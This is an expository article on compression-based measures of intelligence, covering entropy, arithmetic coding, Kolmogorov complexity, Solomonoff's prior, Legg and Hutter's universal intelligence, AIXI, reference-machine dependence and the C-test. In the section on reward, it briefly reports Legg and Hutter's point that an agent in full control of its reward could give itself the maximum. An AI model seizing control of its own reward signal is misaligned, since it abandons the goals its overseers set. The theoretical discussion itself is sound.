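# Compression-based measures of general intelligence and their use in evaluating frontier AI

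## Compression, prediction and the length of programs

Lossless compression rewrites data in a shorter form from which a decoder can rebuild the exact original. It works only where the data contain some regularity, such as a letter that appears more often than others or a rule that generates the whole sequence. A system that finds more of the regularity produces a shorter result, and some researchers have based a definition of intelligence on this. They consider a system more intelligent if it can describe data more briefly, or if it performs better across a very wide range of situations, with simpler situations given more weight. A *compression-based measure* is any score of a system's ability based on either idea.

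Compression-based measures are of practical interest for evaluating frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations now evaluate these models mostly with task-based benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how many the model completes correctly. Much of this work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack or AI research without human supervision. The results bear on whether and to whom a developer releases a model, what safeguards surround it, how closely the developer guards the files that contain it, and whether training of a stronger model goes ahead. Evaluators would like a score that tracks real ability and still has room to rise as models improve. Whether compression can supply one depends on what a compression score measures, which takes some information theory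 to explain.

### What a symbol costs

Suppose a sender encodes each symbol in a stream as a short string of bits, called a codeword. The receiver has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If `0` is a codeword, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of the possible codewords. In general, a codeword of $L$ bits uses up a share $1/2^L$ of the possible codewords.

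A mathematics blog post, stillthinking's *Connections in Math* (2026), presents this as a fixed budget. Short codewords are expensive, and the best policy is to spend on each symbol in proportion to how often it occurs. A symbol of probability $p$ then gets a share $p$ of the space. Setting $1/2^L = p$ gives

$$L = -\log_2 p.$$

A symbol that occurs half the time takes 1 bit to encode, one that occurs once in 1,024 times takes 10 bits, and one that is certain to occur takes none. This number of bits is usually called the symbol's *surprise*.

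Take an alphabet of four letters, a, b, c and d, with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords `0`, `10`, `110` and `111` have exactly the lengths that the formula asks for, and together they use up the whole budget. The average cost is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits per letter,}$$

against 2 bits for a code that ignores the frequencies. This average is the *entropy* of the source. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better on average.

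### Cross-entropy, loss and perplexity

Nobody knows the true frequencies behind English text. A compressor has to work from a model's estimates, so the data come from one distribution, $P$, while the code lengths come from another, $Q$. The average cost is then the *cross-entropy*, $H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x)$. For the four letters, compare a model that has the frequencies right with one that treats all letters alike and one that has them backwards (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2):

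| Letter | True frequency | Bits, correct model | Bits, uniform model | Bits, backwards model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (cross-entropy)** | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |
| **Perplexity** | | 3.36 | 4 | 6.17 |

The excess over 1.75 bits (0.25 for the uniform model, 0.875 for the backwards one) comes from using a wrong model and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cross-entropy is always the entropy of the data plus this excess. A single score is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of it is the entropy of the text. The difference between two models' scores on the same text is easier to interpret because the entropy is the same for both and cancels.

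A language model is a model of this kind. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* is the average surprise of the tokens that actually come next. *Pretraining loss* here means the loss of a base model on text it has not seen. A base model has been trained on text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. Practitioners usually use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats instead of bits; 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats.

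*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, $2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$ in the example. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. The backwards model's perplexity of 6.17 is worse than the 4 obtained by guessing among four letters at random. Language models split text into different tokens, so comparing them requires a common unit, such as bits per byte of the original text.

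### From predictions to a file

The letters in the example have frequencies that are powers of one half, so codewords of whole bits fit them well. Real probabilities seldom have this form. Huffman coding, the best method that gives each symbol its own codeword, can waste up to one bit per symbol. For example, a symbol with probability 0.99 carries about 0.015 bits of information but still takes up a full bit. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) points out that the waste gets worse as models get better, because a good model often assigns a probability close to 1 to the symbol that comes next.

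Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. In the example that Witten and colleagues work through, the alphabet is a, e, i, o, u and an exclamation mark that ends the message, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each symbol owns a slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability. To encode "eaii!", the encoder narrows the interval one symbol at a time:

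- at the start: 0 to 1
- after e: 0.2 to 0.5
- after a: 0.2 to 0.26
- after i: 0.23 to 0.236
- after the second i: 0.233 to 0.2336
- after the exclamation mark: 0.23354 to 0.2336

Any number in the last interval, such as 0.23355, can encode the message. The decoder uses the same model to find that this number lies in the slice for e, then narrows the interval in the same way to recover the remaining symbols. A likely symbol shrinks the interval only a little and so adds few digits to the number.

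The width of the final interval, 0.00006, is the product of the five probabilities. Its negative logarithm is 14.0 bits, which is the sum of the surprises. Witten and colleagues then keep the same coder but change the model to one with the message's own letter frequencies (0.4 for i and 0.2 for each of the others), and the same message then takes about 9.6 bits. Better prediction makes the file shorter because it leaves a wider interval, and specifying a number in a wider interval takes fewer digits.

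The argument also applies to language models. The product of a model's next-token probabilities is the probability it gives to the whole text, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of its losses. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the total overhead of arithmetic coding at no more than 2 bits, regardless of the text's length. The total loss in bits is therefore effectively the size of the compressed file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude that the standard way of training language models already has maximum compression as its objective.

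A compressor can also be used as a predictor, even an ordinary file compressor like gzip. To predict the next symbol, one appends each possible symbol to the text, measures how many bits it adds to the compressed file, and assigns it a probability that halves with every added bit.

The receiver also needs the model to decode the file, so a strict account would add the bits of the model's parameters to the file's length, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. With a large model and a short text, the parameters would make up nearly all of the total.

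### Two files of a million digits

The regularities discussed so far are statistical, in that some symbols are more likely than others, perhaps depending on what came before. stillthinking gives a case where this is not enough. One file holds a million rolls of a ten-sided die, and the other holds the first million digits of π. Each digit makes up about a tenth of each file, and both files pass the usual statistical tests of randomness. A coder that works from digit frequencies needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit, or about 415,000 bytes per file. A few lines of code that compute π can reproduce the second file exactly, but there is almost certainly no program that short for the die rolls.

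The regularity in π is *algorithmic*, meaning that it lies in the process that generates the digits and not in their frequencies. A predictor that computed π as it went along would be nearly certain of every digit and would need almost no bits to encode the digits, but it would first have to find the rule.

Actual language models fall somewhere in between, as Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) illustrate with a small example in *The Kolmogorov Test*. They built a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits to store uncompressed. It starts with an irregular stretch, continues with runs that climb in steps of 3, 1 and 5, and ends by repeating part of the opening. Gzip makes the file longer. A language model with arithmetic coding reduces it to 416 bits. It uses 2 bits for a number late in the first run and 0.04 bits for the last number of the repeated part, but 11 bits at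 the jump from one run to the next, more than the 8 bits needed to store the number directly. A six-line program that specifies the runs and the repetition takes 320 bits, 181 of which encode the irregular opening.

Still, the program is short partly because Yoran and colleagues designed its language for such sequences and included a command for a run of evenly spaced numbers. The program's length would be different in another language, and any definition based on program length has to deal with this.

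### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,l(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$ is the *reference machine*, meaning the programming language or universal computer for which the programs are written. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

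Most strings have no short program, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. The first $n$ digits of π are a rare exception. A program of fixed size can compute them given $n$, which takes roughly $\log n$ bits to specify.

Shannon's entropy is a property of a source, while $K$ is a property of an individual string. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) illustrates the difference with a source that emits every $n$-bit message with equal probability. The best code for that source uses $n$ bits for a message of all zeros, though a program of about $\log n$ bits could print it. On average, the two quantities are nearly equal. For data from any computable distribution, the expected value of $K$ exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution,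 plus a constant.

The dependence on the reference machine has a limit, which is the content of the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

The proof uses a compiler, written in LISP, that runs Java programs. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for $x$ gives a LISP program for $x$. The LISP complexity therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every $x$. A compiler written in Java that runs LISP programs gives the other half of the bound.

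The theorem is less useful for short data, because $C$ can be large relative to the length of the data. No single upper bound on $C$ holds for all pairs of languages. A 100,000-bit compiler is about 3 percent of the length of the million die rolls, but more than 150 times the length of the 592-bit sequence above. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic and consider a statement of the exact complexity of one particular string not very meaningful. This is a weakness for a test made of short items, because changing the reference machine can reverse which of two items counts as simpler.

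A second difficulty is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, another program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is at least $m$ bits. That program consists of a fixed part of $c$ bits plus the number $m$, which takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits to write down. For a large enough $m$, this total is smaller than $m$, so the program would describe the string in fewer than $m$ bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being at least $m$.

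Upper bounds on $K(x)$, by contrast, are easy to find, because $K(x)$ is at most the length of any program that prints $x$. One can run all programs in parallel, a step at a time, and keep track of the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. Its length eventually falls to $K(x)$, but in general nobody can tell when this has happened, because some shorter program is still running and might yet print $x$.

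A common substitute for $K$ is the size of the file that an ordinary compressor produces. Grünwald and Vitányi report that for many compressors this is close to $K$ on most strings of interest. For the digits of π, however, gzip gives a bound something like a thousand times too high. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a computable alternative due to Leonid Levin, which is the minimum of a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

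### Solomonoff's prior

Program length also yields a way to predict. Feed a universal computer a random program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of length $l$ comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so every extra bit halves its weight, and a program 10 bits longer than its rival counts for about a thousandth as much. *Solomonoff's prior* gives a string the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with it:

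$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

The predicted probability of the next symbol is the weight of $x$ followed by that symbol, divided by the weight of $x$ alone. Programs that contradict the data so far drop out, and the rest keep their weights. Hutter describes this as combining Occam's razor, which prefers the simpler explanation, with a principle of Epicurus, which keeps every explanation that fits. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$.

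Delétang and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee in terms of code length. If a program of length $l(q)$ implements a predictor $q$, the Solomonoff predictor needs at most $l(q)$ bits more than $q$ to encode any data. Some program predicts the digits of π perfectly, so the Solomonoff predictor never needs more bits than the length of that program, however many digits it encodes. Like $K$, $M$ depends on the reference machine. It is also uncomputable, as $K$ is, so no computer can run the Solomonoff predictor, which serves instead as an ideal against which real predictors can be compared.

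### Three families of measure

Solomonoff's weights can apply to environments as well as to strings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *universal intelligence* is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Other tests, such as the one by Yoran and colleagues, present a sequence and require a short program that prints it. The length of any correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The remaining tests score a system on how well it predicts text. These are by far the easiest to run, because language-model developers already compute the loss during training.

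## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition, in which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across a "wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter drew this from features common to psychologists' definitions, then formalized each part mathematically.

### The formula, part by part

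The *agent* is the system under test, and the *environment* is whatever it has to deal with, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole simulated world. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action that may depend on everything that has happened so far. How the agent chooses its action does not affect its score. Legg and Hutter use reward because many agents could not understand a description of the goal. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. Since the environment determines what earns reward, choosing an environment also fixes a goal.

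In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a capable agent will notice this after some rounds.

The definition then needs a single number for how well an agent does in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. The standard approach in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, is to shrink each later reward by a fixed factor. With a factor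 of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it lies ten rounds ahead and about 0.004 if it lies a hundred rounds ahead, so there is little point in planning beyond about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a parameter like this. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and the value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then its expected total reward:

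$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,] \le 1.$$

The coin game meets this condition if, for example, a correct guess in round $k$ earns a reward of $2^{-k}$, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Always guessing "one" then has a value of 1/2 with fair coins, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3.

For the "wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter take the set $E$ of all environments that respect this bound and whose probabilities some program can compute. Such environments can still involve chance. No program can predict the flips of a fair coin, but a very short one can state their probabilities. The set is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Each gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine, so longer programs count for less, as in Solomonoff's prior. The universal intelligence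 of the agent is the weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

As with codewords, no program here is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1.

### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter argue informally that this formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities in any environment. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has little weight in the formula because its rules take a fairly long program to specify, and Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in other environments.

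A very basic learner should beat both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments, simple and complex, have some structure that the learner can detect with this table.

Still, the basic learner fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because its table has no entry for the previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, but it fails in an environment that works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives $2^{-(k+1)}$, so climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much over two rounds as resting. An agent that adds up its estimates for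 the next two rewards will climb, while one that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance. Each of these agents generalises the one before it, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score higher. They note that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to show theoretically which of two scores higher.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Legg and Hutter (2006) show in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the sum equals the agent's value in a single environment that is a mixture of all the others. This is like drawing an environment $\mu$ at random, with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and putting the agent into it without telling it which one was drawn.

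AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best possible agent for this situation. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each its weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation and reward, it raises the weight of the environments that made them likely and lowers the weight of the others, as the Solomonoff predictor does. It then calculates the expected reward of each available action over all possible futures, using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest value. This maximises expected reward in the mixture, which is the score, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. That is true almost by definition, and Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. AIXI need not be the best agent in any particular environment. For example, a chess program may well beat it in their first games, before AIXI has worked out the rules.

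Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute $K$ for every environment and then evaluate every possible future. It marks the upper end of the scale.

### The weight of simple environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Agent A gets the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the other two. Agent B gets half the reward in the simplest and the full reward in the other two.

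| Complexity | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.03125 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.25** | **0.157** |

A clearly scores higher, although most people would probably call B the more capable agent. To overtake A, B would have to score 1 to A's 0 in another 96 environments of 10 bits each.

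Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The 100-bit figure does not hold for every reference machine. A single environment of 101 bits has almost no weight, but the number of environments can grow with complexity nearly as fast as their weights shrink, and the total weight beyond 100 bits depends on the machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives a version that holds on every machine: a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Hibbard also points out that no other choice of weights would avoid this, because if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights have to approach zero.

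Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simple environments with Occam's razor. An agent in an unknown environment always has many hypotheses that fit what it has seen, and it needs some way to choose among them. Intelligence tests already reward choosing the simplest. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one. A test should therefore reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler hypothesis, which it does if simpler environments count for more. The reward is only on average because a sensible choice can turn out badly in a particular environment. In another example, a stranger hands over a $10 note each time the player says yes, but will shoot the player for saying yes in the thirteenth round. A sensible player says yes and dies, while a less intelligent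 one may survive by luck, so one such environment should not decide who is more intelligent.

Hibbard replies that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the environments in this measure are questions. A longer program usually poses a harder question, and a harder question should arguably count for more. Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this objection by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. A very complex environment is also very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. But the fact that some complex environments are easy is no reason to give hard ones so little weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

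The reply from Occam's razor works when an evaluator knows only that the agent will face some computable environment. The score is then the agent's expected reward, and B is the worse choice. The reply is much weaker when the evaluator already knows which environments matter, as evaluators of AI systems usually do. The objection therefore does not refute the definition, but it narrows what the score means, and two agents that differ enormously on some long and difficult task may have practically the same score.

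Alexander's own alternative drops the weights and counts each environment as one vote for whichever agent earns more in it, regardless of the margin. In the example above, B would win by two votes to one. With infinitely many voters, however, someone has to specify which sets of environments count as a winning bloc. A free ultrafilter does this without letting a single environment determine the result. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently. Alexander concedes that the method is useless for concrete calculation and values it for the theorems it makes possible.

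### Dependence on the reference machine

The complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits in the example are for one reference machine. On a different machine, the shortest programs for the first two environments might be 5 and 2 bits long. A's score would then fall to 0.031 and B's would rise to 0.267, so B would score higher. No complexity changes by more than 3 bits, which is well within what the invariance theorem allows.

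The theorem offers so little protection because the intelligence measure turns a constant number of bits into a constant factor in the weights, and no growing quantity makes that factor negligible. In prediction, the theorem's constant is often harmless, since it amounts to a limited number of extra errors, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the practice in algorithmic information theory is to prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine. The ranking of two agents generally does not hold for every universal machine.

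Hibbard shows how much the choice of universal machine can distort the score. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program `1` computes that environment and every other program is an ordinary machine's program with a long row of zeros in front. The machine is still universal, since it can run everything. But the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and with 11 zeros, all the others together weigh less than 0.001. The score is then half the agent's reward in that one environment, to within 0.001. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue scores near the top.

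Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extend the argument to AIXI. They take any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They assign nearly all the weight to this environment and the rest to the ordinary mixture. An AIXI with these weights follows the policy unless its expected future reward is already close to zero, because it expects any departure to lead to what Leike and Hutter call hell. Following the policy never changes these weights, because the two environments predict exactly the same observations until the agent departs from it. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

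From this construction and a few similar ones, Leike and Hutter derive several results about the score:

- AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.
- If only a fixed number of rounds counts, there is a machine on which all policies tie.

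Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Earlier work had proved this for AIXI, but the property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. It holds for every policy because, whenever a rival departs from a given policy, some computable environment rewards the policy's choice at that point and punishes the rival's.

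Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could alter the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines were simple, and suggested limiting the machine's own complexity. The rigged machines do not refute this, because Leike and Hutter built them for the purpose and call them unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how briefly each can simulate the others, and proved that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some reference machine, but someone must still choose the reference machine. Requiring short compilers may not even exclude the bad cases. On a machine that makes AIXI dogmatic unless its prospects fall below 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits. The compiler in the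 other direction is about as long as a program for the favoured policy, plus some overhead, and that program is very short if the policy is to do nothing.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests, for the related problem of prediction, that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning the one most people would see as the obvious choice. They could still write programs in other languages if they counted the interpreter's length as part of the program's. Such a convention would make intelligence scores comparable, much as agreeing on a unit does for lengths. Unlike a change of unit, though, a change of machine can reverse the order of two scores, and so which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

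This objection defeats Legg and Hutter's claim that their definition is objective and depends on no subjective criteria. Hutter himself, writing with Leike eight years later, called the score highly subjective. The definition still provides a family of measures, one for each machine, so anyone who reports a score has to say which machine it is for and why that machine is a reasonable choice.

### No free lunch

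The no-free-lunch theorems state that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply because their measure weights environments unequally. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point without the formula, arguing that intelligence is useful for problems in worlds with regularities, which are only some of all possible problems.

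Hibbard shows that without the preference for simplicity, every agent can have the same score, equal to the average of the possible rewards. He replaces programs with machines that have a fixed number of states, weights all of these machines equally, and requires that none ever returns to an earlier state. The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. An agent can visit that state only once, and the two machines are the same up to that point, so it must behave the same way in both. Any reward it gains in one machine is therefore offset by the reward it misses in the other. Across such a collection of environments, the past carries no information about the future, so an agent cannot improve its score by learning.

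If anything, the no-free-lunch argument supports Legg and Hutter, because it shows that a useful measure has to favour environments with regularities, and weighting by program length is one way to do so. Hibbard agrees that some such weighting is necessary and objects only to leaving the choice of machine open. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few environments with very short programs from dominating the measure, and the maximum makes the number of environments finite, so their weights no longer have to shrink with length. Hibbard accepts that the choice of language is still a matter of judgement, because he thinks a good measure has to abstract from the world we know.

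### Reward as the only goal

The score depends only on reward, so a very able agent that ignores the reward and pursues its own aim could score as badly as one that acts at random. Legg and Hutter accept this because they argue that intelligence without a goal to apply it to would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is a fair reason to measure success at some goal, but a low score still does not prove low ability.

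Placing the reward in the environment also keeps it out of the agent's control. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in people the reward is partly internal, as with pain. They also acknowledge that an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and gives the agent its reward. The mathematics does not seem to require reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of other utility functions, which can assign value to whole histories of actions and observations.

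*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the weighted sum assumes rewards from different environments can be added. The bound on total reward only partly justifies this assumption, because it sets a maximum without fixing the scale below it. Alexander notes that any environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are multiplied by 0.00001. Success there takes the same ability but adds almost nothing to the score. The formula is still consistent, but someone who thinks intelligence consists of several abilities with no common scale has no reason to accept a single number for it.

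### Computing cost

An agent's score does not depend on how much computation it uses. An agent that needs a billion years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score without learning, by looking up AIXI's first moves in a stored table that covers enough rounds.

Legg and Hutter defend leaving computational efficiency out of the measure. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research but not as part of the concept of intelligence, and they say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table. The measure does reward data efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer observations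 starts collecting reward sooner.

Others include limits in their definitions of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Pei Wang's definition alongside Legg and Hutter's. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, so AIXI, with its unlimited computation, would be a poor example. François Chollet's later measure is about how efficiently a system learns new skills. These researchers disagree about what the word "intelligence" should mean, and the formula cannot settle that. Any actual test, though, has to set a time limit, and which agent scores highest may depend on that limit.

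### A score that nobody can compute

Nobody can measure universal intelligence directly, because no program can compute $K$ or the weights that depend on it, and no tester can run an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter do not consider this an objection to their definition, which they compare to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no regularity that would allow compression. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. But if randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

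The comparison with randomness is a good one in part, and researchers still use the Legg–Hutter definition without computing anyone's score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the idea of a continuum of scores as the inspiration for its notions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and places AIXI at the end of the scale. The comparison is weaker on the choice of reference machine, because the ranking of agents depends on that choice, whereas the randomness of an infinite sequence does not.

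To make the test runnable, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's, and testing the agent on a finite sample of environments. They think counting running time also makes intuitive sense, since few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. The tester could draw environments at random or go through the programs from shortest to longest. In the second case, the tester would have to reset the agent's memory after each environment, or the agent might learn the order.

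## Running the formal measures on people and programs

In 1998, before Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a finite sample of environments, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test (C for comprehension), which graded its questions by program length. It was an early part of what became *universal psychometrics*, which *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines as the evaluation of cognitive features in people, other animals, computers, and mixtures or groups of these. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) presents the argument that such tests should be based on algorithmic information theory, because the Turing test and ordinary IQ tests take people as their standard.

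### The C-test

The person taking the C-test sees a series of letters and says which letter comes next. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three of the items:

| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The series of difficulty 9 moves forward three letters at a time. The series of difficulty 12 interleaves two simpler series, "a, z, y, x", which runs backwards, and "a, c, e, g".

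The authors of an IQ test usually find out how hard an item is by giving it to many people. In the C-test, the difficulty comes from a calculation. The series are the outputs of programs for a very simple machine, which has three registers that each hold one letter and an alphabet that wraps around from z to a. The difficulty of a series $x$ is Levin's variant of its complexity, with $l(p)$ for a program's length and $t(p)$ for its running time:

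$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,l(p) + \log_2 t(p)\,\}.$$

For a program that runs for a million steps, the total is therefore about 20 bits more than its length. Unlike $K$, this quantity is computable. Once some program has printed $x$ with a total of $c$ bits, any program with a smaller total must be shorter than $c$ bits and finish within $2^c$ steps, so only finitely many candidates remain. The search can still be enormous. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs.

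A series may also have several defensible continuations. Hernández-Orallo therefore kept only series whose simplest explanation accounts for every letter and has no competing explanation of similar complexity. This makes the choice of reference machine less important too, because a different answer becomes the simplest only if changing the machine offsets a large difference in complexity.

The total score is the sum, over all difficulties $h$, of the share of correct answers multiplied by $h^e$. With $e = 0$, all difficulties count equally. With $e = 1$, difficulty 14 counts twice as much as difficulty 7. Universal intelligence instead gives less weight to more complex environments, so an environment that is 7 bits more complex has 1/128 of the weight.

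In early trials, people got fewer items right as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test. Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary. The difficulty result is still good evidence for the theory, because the difficulty was calculated without any data about people. The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence, because IQ tests contain many questions of the same kind.

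### A small program with an average IQ

Before researchers gave the C-test to machines, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) showed in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* why the results might mean little. Their Perl program, about 960 lines long, uses keywords to identify the type of question and then applies a fixed rule. For a number series, it checks a few common patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or the Fibonacci series.

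The program averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and its lowest score on any test was 59. It did well on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on general knowledge and language.

The average score overstates the program's ability. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions in a format that it could read, and they had not yet implemented several common question types, including number matrices, directions and codes. When they could not enter a multiple-choice question, they gave the program the score expected from guessing. The program did succeed on series questions, but it used a few rules that are useless for almost anything else.

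Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner reads out fixed questions with known answers, whereas the judge in a Turing test can react to what the candidate has said. A short test can be informative about people because a person who completes series well tends to do well on many other mental tasks. The same correlation may not hold in a program, especially one written for the test.

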